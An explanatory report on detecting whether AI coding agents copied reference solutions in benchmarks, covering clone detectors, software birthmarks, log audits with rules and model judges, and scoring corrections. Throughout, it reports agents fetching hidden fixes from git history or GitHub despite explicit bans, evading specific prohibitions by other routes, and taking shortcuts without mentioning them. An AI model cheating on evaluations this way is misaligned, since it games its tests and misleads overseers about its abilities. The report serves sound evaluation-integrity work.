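A model that has memorised a patch and a model that has just read it on GitHub can submit exactly the same code, so comparing a submission with the reference solution cannot distinguish the two cases. Shen and colleagues call the patches that resemble the reference solution memorised, but an agent that had found the developers' fix online would have received the same DiffBLEU score.

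*Cross-Context Verification* proposes running the same task several times in separate sessions, on the theory that a model will repeat a memorised answer but vary one that it works out. This may help with long solutions, but honest attempts at a one-line fix with one natural form will also agree. An agent that looks up the same GitHub page each time will repeat itself too.

Distinctive details are better evidence that the agent had access to the solution. Independent programmers may choose the same condition, but they are unlikely to write the same long comment about it. The SWE-bench script removes added comments, so this evidence is lost. Anthropic used another Claude model to screen Claude Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results, estimating the probability that each patch was memorised. The auditing model gave weight to distinctive comments and discounted overlap that a competent programmer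 would produce independently. If the check flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. This is a cautious way to correct for memorisation, but an identical comment could come from either memory or a web page.

The benchmark can sometimes help distinguish recall from retrieval. OpenAI's tests for recall found less contamination on SWE-Bench Pro than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. So when a frontier model later submitted word-for-word copies on 351 Pro tasks, retrieval from GitHub was the more likely explanation. But OpenAI had tested older models, and the E2E-SWE results show that some newer models can reproduce far more code than their predecessors. An evaluator who used OpenAI's February result to rule out recall could wrongly conclude that a newer model had looked up a solution it had recalled.

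## Can tools that compare meaning or behaviour catch a full rewrite?

A full rewrite can defeat JPlag and similar tools because they compare how code is written. Other tools try to compare what code does and look for type 4 clones, which do the same job with different code. These tools should match the original `clean_isbn` function, which removes hyphens with a loop, to the one-line version that calls `replace`.

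### Four kinds of tool

A trained classifier learns from pairs of code fragments labelled "clone" or "not a clone". CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code and ordinary language, takes both fragments together as input and converts them into a list of numbers, which a final layer uses to predict the label. ASTNN, another classifier, splits each program's syntax tree into smaller trees and then encodes them.

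An embedding model computes a separate list of numbers for each fragment, called its embedding. Fragments with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026), in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, give the example of two Python functions that add up the rows of a table, one with nested loops and the other with the built-in function `map`. Their syntax has almost nothing in common, but their embeddings should be close. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

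sim(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖),

which treats the embeddings z₁ and z₂ as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the very short embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The tool reports a clone if the similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model can be useless for another. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) used ChatGPT-4o to write short summaries of functions in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, and then compared embeddings of the summaries. With a threshold of 0.8, one embedding model found 31% of the clones and correctly rejected 84% of the other pairs. Another found 93% of the clones but rejected none of the other pairs.

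A language-model judge needs no labelled training pairs. The evaluator puts both programs in a prompt and asks whether they do the same thing.

Execution-based tools run both programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. One version, differential fuzzing, automatically generates many inputs and looks for any that produce different outputs. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) used it to check whether six language models had preserved a program's behaviour while restructuring its code. Some programs can't run because they depend on unavailable or unsafe software. For these, Kachroo's *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (2026) uses one language model to propose inputs that might reveal a difference and two others to separately predict the outputs.

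### Why every tool has to approximate

No program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no general procedure can answer a question about what programs compute unless the answer is the same for all programs.

Two short functions show why. Let `P` be any program.

```python
def f(x):
    return 0

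def g(x):
    run(P)
    return 0
```

The functions are equivalent if `P` eventually finishes, but if `P` runs forever, `g` never returns anything. A tool that could compare any two functions could therefore tell whether any given program `P` ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

Despite the theorem, it is possible to prove that two particular programs are equivalent, and doing so is easy for the loop and `replace` versions of `clean_isbn`. But a general tool for checking equivalence must sometimes be wrong, give no answer or run forever.

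Classifiers, embeddings and language-model judges only estimate whether two programs are equivalent, while execution-based tools can test only a limited number of inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that one differing output proves that two programs are not equivalent, but matching outputs don't show that they agree on untested inputs. For example, the type 3 version of `clean_isbn` also trims blanks from the ends of the text. Its output can differ from the original's only when the input has such blanks, so testing a thousand ordinary book numbers would not reveal the difference.

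### HyClone: a language model followed by test runs

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *HyClone*, combined a language-model judge with execution. The model first decides whether two Python functions are clones. If it answers no, HyClone checks that answer by running the code:

1. The model writes a set of test inputs for each function.
2. HyClone discards inputs that cause errors and asks for more if too few remain.
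3. It runs both functions on both sets of inputs.
4. It reports a clone if the outputs match on at least 80% of the inputs in each set.

The researchers tested HyClone on 751 pairs of functions, with 16 inputs per function.

| Model | Recall, alone | Recall, HyClone | Precision, alone | Precision, HyClone | Non-clones rejected, alone | Non-clones rejected, HyClone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% | 81% | 53% | 51% | 99% | 83% |
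| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 85% | 54% | 50% | 90% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 85% | 53% | 49% | 87% | 80% |

Running the code found many clones that the models had missed, but about half of the reported clones were false positives. HyClone can't correct a model's false positives, because it runs only the pairs that the model rejects. The 80% rule adds more errors. If three of the 16 inputs in each set had blanks at the ends, the original `clean_isbn` and the version that trims blanks would still agree on 13 of 16, or 81%, and HyClone would classify them as clones.

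Using more inputs removes some of these errors but misses more real clones. With GPT-4o-mini, going from one input to 50 cut false positives from 190 to 102. Recall also fell from 90% to 74%, presumably because some pairs labelled as equivalent behave differently on unusual inputs.

The models' judgements were not always stable either. When a follow-up message in the same conversation questioned its answers, DeepSeek-V3 reversed 76% of them. The other two models reversed fewer than 5% of theirs.

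### How BigCloneBench came to contain false clones

Many published results for type 4 detectors look much better than HyClone's, with F1 scores above 90%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. GPT-4o-mini alone had a precision of 53% but a recall of only 6%, which gives an F1 of 11%. HyClone with DeepSeek-V3 reached an F1 of 63%.

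Many of the high scores come from BigCloneBench, a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods labelled as clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul traced how the pairs were labelled. The makers of BigCloneBench chose 43 common functions, such as copying a file, and searched a large body of open-source code for methods that might perform them. People judged each method separately and could accept it even if the chosen function was only a small part of what it did. Software then labelled every pair of methods accepted for the same function as clones.

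For "copy file", there were 3,084 accepted methods and 6 examples written by the makers. Pairing each of these 3,090 methods with every other produced 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 clone pairs, and nobody checked any of them by hand. One accepted method uploads a file to an FTP server, so it is labelled a clone of a method that copies a file between two folders, and of every other accepted method that copies a file as part of a larger job.

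Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul sampled 406 pairs from the group with the least text in common, which makes up about 95% of the labelled clones. They counted a pair as a clone only if both methods had the same main purpose, and 27 of the 406 met this standard. After weighting the sample to match the whole group, they estimated that 93.9% of the group's labels were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.5% to 96.2%.

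A looser definition of a clone would lower this figure, but the labels would still be poor. Even if all 42 pairs on which the two researchers initially disagreed counted as clones, the estimate would be 84.4%. Some labels were wrong by any definition. For example, two methods were labelled "transpose a matrix", but one calculates the distances between points and the other generates a random network.

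The researchers also reviewed 179 papers that had used BigCloneBench and concluded that the bad labels might weaken the claims of 128, though they don't claim that all of those results are wrong. A detector scores lower when it correctly rejects a mislabelled pair, and may score higher if it has learned some accidental feature of the dataset. They cite a study in which a simple model did well on BigCloneBench just by matching the names in the code. An evaluator who trusted such a score might choose a detector that could miss copied code after any renaming.

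### Unfamiliar functions

Another problem with the high scores is that researchers usually split the pairs at random into training and test data. A classifier may then be trained on some pairs that calculate Fibonacci numbers and tested on others. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, tested three classifiers on functions absent from their training pairs. When they trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, F1 fell by 31 percentage points on average, and by 48 in the worst case. CodeBERT did best, averaging 71.5% over three tests with unfamiliar functions, compared with 95% on familiar ones.

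They also tested three language models, giving each a prompt with one example of a clone pair and one of a non-clone pair. F1 fell by only 3 points on average when the examples came from a different function. But F1 was only 63% to 70% even with examples from the same function, and the best model reached about 69% with examples from a different one.

BigCloneBench's labels may explain part of those low scores, because a language model is marked wrong when it correctly rejects a pair mislabelled as clones. The same models scored 95% to 99% on a dataset of C programs in which two programs count as clones if they solve the same exercise. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also found that embeddings separated clones from non-clones almost perfectly on six other datasets but did much worse on BigCloneBench.

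These tools are therefore best at recognising that two programs solve the same problem. Evaluators of coding agents already know that two patches solve the same problem if both pass the same task's tests.

### Results from 2026

Some recent detectors do very well on clean data. Marchezan and colleagues report F1 scores of 92% for Python, 97% for Java and 98% for C# with their new embedding model. They tested it on GPTCloneBench, which is closer to the problem of disguised copies than most test sets because its makers produced the clones by giving existing code to a GPT model.

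These tools' scores can fall sharply when someone deliberately disguises the code. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on pairs of programs from up to three datasets, before and after automatically editing one program in each pair without changing its behaviour. Specialised detectors had an F1 above 90% before the edits in 25 detector-dataset combinations, and F1 fell by at least 10 points in 21 of them. On a set of programming-contest solutions, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 94% to 20%, and four detectors based on prompting a model lost between 8 and 41 points.

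On that set, most of the specialised detectors no longer scored clones reliably higher than other pairs, so a different threshold couldn't have restored their accuracy. The edits left algorithms and library calls unchanged, so a full rewrite would alter the code considerably more.

Language-model judges also have trouble with difficult programs. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026) used human-written programs from programming contests and counted two programs as equivalent if both passed all the tests. When both were in the same language, OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 80% to 84% of the equivalent pairs. As the problems got harder, the share of equivalent pairs it recognised fell from 83% to 54%, and the share of non-equivalent pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 6% to 33%.

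Sun and colleagues also gave o4-mini 900 pairs three times each, and its answers varied on 18% of them. It was wrong at least twice on 81 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both failed on 24 of those 81. The researchers examined 72 of the 81 and attributed 17 to problems with the labels rather than to mistakes by o4-mini.

### Shared function does not show shared origin

The main objection to using these tools as evidence of copying would remain even with better models and cleaner labels. Two correct solutions to the same task should behave alike, whoever wrote them, so a perfect type 4 detector would flag every honest correct solution along with every disguised copy.

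The value of a match as evidence depends on how much more often copies match than independent solutions do:

P(match | copied) / P(match | independent)

Suppose an evaluator uses HyClone with GPT-4o-mini, which found 81% of equivalent pairs. Any solution that passes the hidden tests is roughly equivalent to the reference solution, so HyClone should flag about 81% of disguised copies and about 81% of honest solutions. The ratio of these two rates is about 1, which means that a match gives almost no information about copying. HyClone also correctly rejected 83% of non-clones, but this doesn't help separate honest solutions from copies, because the functions in those pairs did different things.

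In practice, the ratio may be slightly above 1 because some judges are also influenced by how the code looks. Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini was more likely to call two programs equivalent if they looked alike, even after controlling for whether they were equivalent. This could make lightly edited copies slightly easier to detect, but JPlag measures that resemblance directly, and a full rewrite removes most of it.

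Common programming problems have many independent solutions. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for texts equivalent to items from two programming benchmarks. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists, while the code in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The researchers point out that such duplicates can result from independent reinvention as well as from leaks.

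Comparing meaning is more useful for finding copies of the reference solution than for showing that an agent copied it. An embedding search could find some of the reworked copies that a text search misses, and the evaluators could then block the pages that contain them or compare the agent's patch with them. The search would also return many independent solutions, but those are worth blocking too, because an agent that reads one during the test has still looked up an answer.

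### Details that could reveal a common origin

To show where code came from, an evaluator needs a feature that the task doesn't require and that other programmers would be unlikely to include. It could be an unusual constant, a mistake, an unnecessary step, or a particular response to inputs that the tests don't cover.

Suppose a task asks only for a function that removes hyphens from book numbers, and the official solution is this:

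```python
def clean_isbn(text):
    digits = ""
    for ch in text[:40]:
        if ch != "-": digits += ch
    return digits or "0"
```

It ignores everything after the 40th character and returns `"0"` if nothing is left. The task description mentions neither detail, and the hidden tests contain only ordinary book numbers. An agent submits this:

```python
def normalise(code):
    cleaned = code[:40].replace("-", "")
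    return cleaned if cleaned else "0"
```

The loop and all the original names are gone, so a matching tool would find little in common. But the two functions agree on unusual inputs where a simple `replace` would give a different result:

| Input | Official solution | Agent's patch | Simple `replace` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0-306-40615-2` | `0306406152` | `0306406152` | `0306406152` |
| Three hyphens | `0` | `0` | Empty text |
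| 45 digits | First 40 digits | First 40 digits | All 45 digits |

Every correct solution gives the output in the first row, so that row isn't evidence of copying, but the other two might be. Suppose that 2% of independent solutions stop after 40 characters and 5% return `"0"` when nothing is left. If the two choices are unrelated, only one independent solution in 1,000 would do both.

The evaluator would have to rule out innocent explanations before relying on such a number. The project's database might allow only 40 characters, and its other functions might return `"0"` for missing values. A careful agent that read the surrounding code would then make both choices. Shared mistakes can also have an innocent explanation, since two programmers who misread the same sentence in the task description may produce the same bug.

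The best way to find out how common a detail is would be to collect many solutions to the same task from programmers or agents that had no access to the official one. An evaluator could then run these solutions, the suspected patch and the official solution on inputs outside the hidden tests, and look for cases where the patch agrees with the official solution but most of the others don't. This uses the same method as differential fuzzing but looks for unusual agreement instead of differences.

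Tools that compare behaviour should find some differences between patches. When Kachroo tested his tool on bug fixes for whole projects, it exposed differences in behaviour that the projects' own tests had missed. But he was checking whether patches were equivalent, not whether one was derived from another, and no study appears to have used such a comparison to detect copying by coding agents.

Even a reliable version would miss many copies. An agent that understands the official solution may drop its oddities and submit a simple `replace`. A fix that changes one character may have no oddities. An odd detail can also come from the model's memory, like the Django parameter name that GPT-5.2 recalled.

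### Software birthmarks

Research on software birthmarks directly addresses where a program came from. A birthmark is a set of features extracted from a program that should remain recognisable after someone copies and changes the program. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026) describes two properties that a good birthmark needs. Resilience means that a program and a modified copy still have similar birthmarks, and credibility means that independently written programs have different ones.

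Static birthmarks come from the code itself, and dynamic ones from observing the program as it runs. Dynamic birthmarks tend to survive rewriting better but depend on the chosen inputs. Some birthmarks record which library functions a program calls, because a copier can't easily change these without changing what the program does. This helps much less when comparing two patches that fix the same bug, since both may need the same calls.

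In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested birthmarks on code rewritten by language models. They asked ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to change the syntax and structure of 352 Java files without changing what the files did. They then compiled the results and used the set of short overlapping runs of instructions in each compiled file as its birthmark, much as MinHash uses runs of tokens.

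Runs of two instructions worked best, with an average score of 0.83. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of copies correctly matched and the share of unrelated files correctly rejected. If both shares were 0.83, the method would miss about one rewrite in six and wrongly flag about one unrelated file in six. Error rates on new files would probably be higher, because the researchers chose the best cutoff using the same files they used for the reported score.

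The unrelated files in the comparison came from other projects and usually did something else, so a birthmark could tell them apart from copies just from differences in what they do. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a birthmark could distinguish a rewritten copy from an honest solution to the same task, which is the distinction that matters most to evaluators.

Neither birthmark study tested coding agents. A test would need two groups of successful patches for the same tasks, one from agents that had read the official solution and rewritten it, and one from agents that never had access to it. The patches would also have to be long enough, since small pieces of code can resemble each other by chance, as Fedorov and colleagues warn. Their language-model experiment used only files with more than 30 lines of code, far more than many fixes in SWE-bench Verified contain.

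## Can the agent's activity log show copying that its code does not?

An activity log can show that an agent opened the official solution even when the agent's code looks nothing like it. Superconductor, a company that makes a shared workspace for programmers and coding agents, found such cases in a benchmark it made from pull requests to its own software. The agents received descriptions of the work but were not supposed to see the merged code.

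In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran says the audit began when a solution by an agent running on the model Composer 2.5 looked very close to the team's own. The log showed that the agent had searched the project's pull requests, fetched the newest code, found the exact commit and applied it to its working copy.

The team then audited 339 runs and found that the agent had retrieved the solution in 49 of them. It reused the code directly in 32 of these runs, and in the other 17 it read the solution and relied on it without directly copying it. A matching tool would probably catch most of the 32 but could easily miss the 17. Rajendhran doesn't explain how the auditors decided that an agent had relied on a solution and not merely read it.

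Retrieval had been uncommon until the team tested Grok 4.5, which showed signs of it in 20 of 30 runs. Finding no retrieval in older models is therefore weak evidence that a new model won't do it.

### Flagging runs by rule, then judging them

People can seldom read every log. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluation can use 100 million to a billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per task. Wang and colleagues therefore used two stages to audit SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks in which agents add features to Python projects.

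Wang and colleagues count a run as retrieval if the agent views the reference implementation, or content directly derived from it, by any route. They don't count reading the project's current files, installing its declared dependencies or reading the functional tests. They also don't count listing earlier commits without opening them, because they consider commit hashes and titles uninformative, but a title such as "Remove spaces as well as hyphens in clean_isbn" would reveal most of a small fix.

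In the first stage, a program scans every command and flags a run if the agent did any of the following:

- read a version of the project other than the current one
- fetched something from a site that hosts code
- installed a specific version of a package
- read a file in a folder of installed packages or vendored code

In the second stage, a language model reads each flagged log and judges whether the agent obtained the reference implementation and, if so, how. It cites the steps that show this.

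The rules flagged about a quarter of the 5,174 runs, or roughly 1,290. The judge confirmed retrieval in 16% of all runs, or about 830, so it dismissed roughly a third of the flags. Most of the confirmed cases involved the project history.

The judge did not review the other 3,880 or so runs. Any retrieval the rules missed was also missed by the audit, so the audit's false-negative rate is unknown. The rules are broad, but an agent can avoid them unintentionally. For example, it can start Python, import an installed package and print a function's source code without naming the folder where the file is stored.

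Reading a random sample of unflagged logs would show how many cases the rules could have missed. If people read 300 of them carefully and found no retrieval, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate among unflagged runs was below 1%, which would mean fewer than 39 missed cases. If the judge was right about the flagged runs, the rules would then have caught at least 95% of all retrievals. Wang and colleagues report neither such a sample nor an error rate for the judge.

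*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study of agents that write solvers for logic problems, used one automated check to search the logs for network access and another to search the submitted code for bundled solvers written by others. People reviewed every run that these checks labelled as cheating and several unflagged runs, but too few unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the checks missed. The study still shows the value of examining both the log and the code, because each check flagged four candidates and only one candidate was on both lists.

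Evaluators can also send every run to the judge. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes a system in which rules first search for suspicious commands and Claude Sonnet 5 then judges every run. The model receives the task prompt, a list of the submitted files and whatever the rules found, but not the whole log. If the rules find nothing, it has little evidence of retrieval.

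### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI used a language-model tool to search logs from its past evaluations, and people checked every successful case of cheating the tool reported. On the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, the review found three cases of GPT-5 using a published answer or walkthrough to solve a challenge, and one case of o3 doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, it found successful copying only on the two tasks where o3 had read newer library code.

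The logs also recorded behaviour that didn't lead to a copied solution. Claude Opus 4 searched the project history for a number from the tests and found a later commit that changed related tests, but CAISI found no case where the model had viewed the official fix. On other tasks, o3 tried and failed to make the tests run on the newer version of the library that was installed. Neither the score nor a comparison with the reference solution would reveal these attempts.

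The human checks removed false positives from the reported successes, but they couldn't reveal cases the tool had missed. CAISI warns that such cases may exist and that its figures show what the tool detected, not how often each model cheats. The figures are also hard to compare with the 16% on SusVibes, because Wang and colleagues counted every run in which the agent viewed the reference, whether or not it succeeded.

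CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the evaluators improved the tool. They started with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search, because removing false positives later was easier than finding missed cases. Each reviewer had to cite message numbers so that a person could check the evidence, and the evaluators saved people's verdicts to test later versions.

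Giving the reviewers the official patch made them considerably more reliable. They can recognise the patch in a command's output instead of guessing whether the agent found the answer or some unrelated code. CAISI also tells its reviewers whether the run succeeded, because they had trouble working this out from the log.

### Rules that punish honest work

Using the rules alone, without a judge, is cheaper. *FEATUREBENCH* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to catch agents that install the published version of a package and read the missing feature in its source code. It searches each log for signs that the agent read a file in the folder where Python keeps its libraries, and flags any run with a match as possible cheating.

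The same folder usually contains the project's dependencies and Python's standard library. An agent that checks how Python's `json` module reports an error would trigger the flag, even though that module doesn't contain the answer to the task. The rule also misses some real copying. Its patterns match the command `cat` or the word "reading" directly before the folder's path, so an agent that opens the file with `head` may not be flagged.

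In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) goes further and rejects runs automatically. It bars agents from using `git log` and `git show`, which display a project's past changes and may reveal the fix. Where it can't disable these commands in an agent's settings, it marks any successful run as failed if either appears in the activity log.

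Programmers routinely use these commands, for example to find when a bug entered the code or how the project handled a similar problem. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 agents ran Git commands, most commonly `git log`, but 290 never retrieved the solution. A ban on all Git commands would have failed all 290 of those runs, and a ban on `git log` alone would probably have failed many of them.

| What triggers the rule | Honest action it catches | Copying it can miss |
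|---|---|---|
| `git log` or `git show` | Finding out when a bug appeared | Bringing in the fixed files with `git checkout` |
| `cat` on a file in Python's library folder | Reading how a dependency works | Opening the same file with `head` |
| Any download from a site that hosts code | Fetching a dependency | Downloading the fixed release from a package site |
| Any internet search | Looking up an error message | Reading a copy already on the disk |

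Wang and colleagues use a rule like the third, and CAISI's early reviewers used the fourth. Both rules flag many honest runs, but this does little harm because they only select runs for closer inspection. When a rule is used to decide the result, its mistakes change the score. They can also change the ranking, because an agent that routinely checks a project's history will lose more honest runs than one that doesn't.

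Automatic rules still have advantages. They take little effort to run, they treat the same command the same way every time, and anyone can check the result. If the prompt bans `git log` and the agent can do the task without it, failing a run that uses it is defensible. But the run fails for breaking a rule about commands, so evaluators shouldn't count it as copying.

### When judges disagree

Language-model judges can consider what a command was for, but they sometimes disagree. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProgramBench*, where an agent receives a working program and its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way. In one experiment, they gave agents internet access but told them not to look up the original source. Nine judges, three from each of three models, then read every log. A run counted as cheating if at least five judges found a violation.

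The judges flagged 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. They split on 40% to 57% of tasks for the first three models. Their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two cases show why the judges disagreed. While rebuilding a program called handlr, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of several libraries stored on the machine. Five judges called this a violation. The other four considered it legitimate because the files belonged to the libraries, not to handlr. While rebuilding codesnap, the same model read the project's public documentation online. Four judges called this a violation and five did not.

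Judges on both sides of the handlr vote described much the same actions but disagreed about whether the rule covered them. A clearer definition could settle many such cases. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, for example, reading a dependency doesn't count as retrieval, because the dependency's code isn't the reference implementation. CAISI found that clearer task instructions reduced false positives in its log reviews.

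Yang and colleagues doubted that better wording would be enough. When they prohibited specific behaviours, the more capable models found other ways to get the source, such as importing the project through a package manager. It also became hard to explain which actions were permitted and which were forbidden. The team gave up on detection and blocked all internet access.

### Checking judges against people

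Judges can agree with each other often and still be wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 to judge whether agents had exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of runs, and each judge matched their labels in only 19 of the 25 clear cases (76%). When the judges agreed with each other, their verdict matched the human label in 18 of 23 cases. This set was meant to examine disagreements, so it can't give an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy. The study also tested planted shortcuts rather than copied solutions.

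*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three model judges with human annotators on 200 runs, each labelled by three people. When asked whether the agent had read the files it needed and no others, the judges agreed with the majority of annotators on 85% to 96.5% of runs. Agreement fell to between 68.5% and 72% on whether the agent had met the task's requirements, a question that required following all its actions through a long log.

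Judges may therefore be fairly good at telling whether an agent opened a particular file. Deciding whether the agent relied on the file is closer to the experiment's second question, because the judge has to connect events that may be hundreds of steps apart. However, neither question was about copied solutions.

Agreement rates can also mislead when copying is rare. If only two of 200 runs contain copying, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 99% of the runs. Evaluators need to know what share of the copies the judge found and what share of the honest runs it wrongly flagged.

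*trajectory-judge* (2026) shows why both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate matter. It inserted faults into the logs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It flagged correct runs at the same rate, because the text it saw was identical, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When the judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faulty runs and none of the correct ones.

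Mohl and colleagues come closest to testing what evaluators of coding agents need. They built AI scanners to detect four problems in agent logs, including "ground truth access", where the agent could see information that would let it pass without doing the intended task. They tested the scanners on logs from several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and people reviewed 742 of the logs. The scanners found real problems in five benchmarks, including some problems that a random check by hand would probably have missed. They also missed some cases, and their performance varied substantially with the benchmark, the type of problem and the model that ran the scanner.

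The reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling the test logs, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The category is also wider than retrieval, because it includes answers the model seems to remember and task descriptions that reveal too much.

Clear violations were so rare in the logs used for development that Mohl and colleagues had to create artificial ones. They also calculated how many logs an evaluator must check before concluding that a problem is uncommon. Suppose 5% of runs contain a violation and the scanner detects half of them. The chance that it finds none in n logs is

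(1 − 0.05 × 0.5)ⁿ,

which falls below 5% at about 120 logs. People who detect 80% of violations would need about 75. Finding nothing in 20 logs would therefore be weak evidence that an agent doesn't copy.

### How many flags are correct?

A detector's precision falls as copying becomes rarer, and some benchmarks have far more copying than others. Suppose a detector catches 90% of runs with copying and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If p is the share of runs with copying, the share of flags that are correct is

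0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 runs.

| Runs with copying | Copies flagged | Honest runs flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 360 | 30 | 92% |
| 160 (16%) | 144 | 42 | 77% |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | about 50 | 15% |

All three rates are realistic. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 16% overall and up to 40% for one model. Yang and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the solutions in each of the 20 most recent SWE-bench Verified submissions had used later commits. The benchmark's maintainers closed that loophole in October 2025. Jain's audit at Cursor found a rate above 40%.

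The same detector can therefore be useful on one benchmark and harmful on another. If 1% of runs contain copying and the agent honestly solves 700 of the 1,000 tasks, automatically failing every flagged run would remove about 35 honest successes and lower the score by 3.5 percentage points. Copying could have raised the score by at most 1 point, so the correction would distort it more than the copying did.

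A person could fix this by reading the 59 or so flagged logs, which is much less work than reading all 1,000. For 90% of the flags to be correct without human help, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one honest run in 1,000. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs known to be honest to be 95% confident that it was this accurate.

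An evaluator who only wants to know how common copying is can correct for the detector's errors without identifying each case. If q is the share of runs flagged, the estimated share with copying is

(q − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05).

In the second row of the table, the detector flags 186 of 1,000 runs, and the formula gives an estimated share with copying of 16%. When copying is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. In the last row, the detector flags about 5.9% of runs. If its true false-positive rate were 4% instead of 5%, the estimated share with copying would be about 2% instead of about 1%.

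### What a log can leave out

It is easier to tell from a log that an agent saw the official solution than that it relied on it, but the order of events sometimes helps. If the agent had already written a fix that passed its own tests, then opened the official solution and changed nothing, the solution probably didn't contribute to the result. If the agent was stuck, read the official solution and immediately rewrote its code along the same lines, it is much more likely to have relied on the solution. Evaluators can check this more easily if they save the agent's code after every step.

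Logs may also be incomplete. Some cut off long outputs, and others may omit the work of subagents or the results of a search tool run by the model's provider. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. The command `git checkout` can replace a faulty file with the fixed one without displaying any code, so the log contains the command but not the solution. An evaluator may have to rerun the command in a copy of the original environment to find out what the agent obtained. An evaluator could also wrongly conclude that the agent obtained the fix when the command to download it had failed.

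An agent's commands and their output are stronger evidence than its explanation of its work, because the agent may take a shortcut without mentioning it. For example, the log can contain the command that opened the official solution even if the agent never mentions that solution.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) argues that automatic labels on agent logs should come with their evidence and a note on whether they apply. For retrieval, each label could quote the commands it is based on and state whether the log includes their output. A reader could then distinguish a run in which the agent opened nothing suspicious from one in which the log is not enough to tell.

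### When to reject a run

*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, defines four verdicts for a judge that reads the agent's log. The judge may call a run "cheat" only if the log contains concrete evidence, such as access to a hidden solution. Ordinary use of Git or the network isn't enough. If the evidence is missing, cut off or contradictory, the verdict is "uncertain", and if the judge can't read the log, it is "error". A "clean" verdict requires a sufficiently complete log, and even then the agent may have cheated in ways the log doesn't show.

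Evaluators have to tell agents what is forbidden before applying such verdicts. CAISI found that its instructions had been unclear. On Cybench, it hadn't told models that they couldn't look up answers online. On CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known security flaws, it had banned looking up additional vulnerability details. Under that rule, a strict judge could have rejected a run for downloading the affected software's source code, which CAISI considered reasonable. The new rule allows agents to inspect that source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw or working attacks.

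Clear rules make verdicts fairer, but they don't stop agents from copying. In SusVibes, agents copied even though the prompt explicitly forbade it. CAISI therefore recommends enforcing the rules. If violations are rare, evaluators can find them after the test and discard the affected runs. If violations are common, CAISI suggests adding a judge to the scoring system that automatically fails those runs.

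These two remedies produce different scores. Suppose an agent passes 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%, and the logs show that it retrieved the solution in 50 of the successful runs. Counting those runs as failures gives 300 out of 500, or 60%. Discarding them gives 300 out of 450, or 67%. If the agent could have solved 20 of those 50 tasks without help, its score without retrieval would have been 64%, which neither remedy gives.

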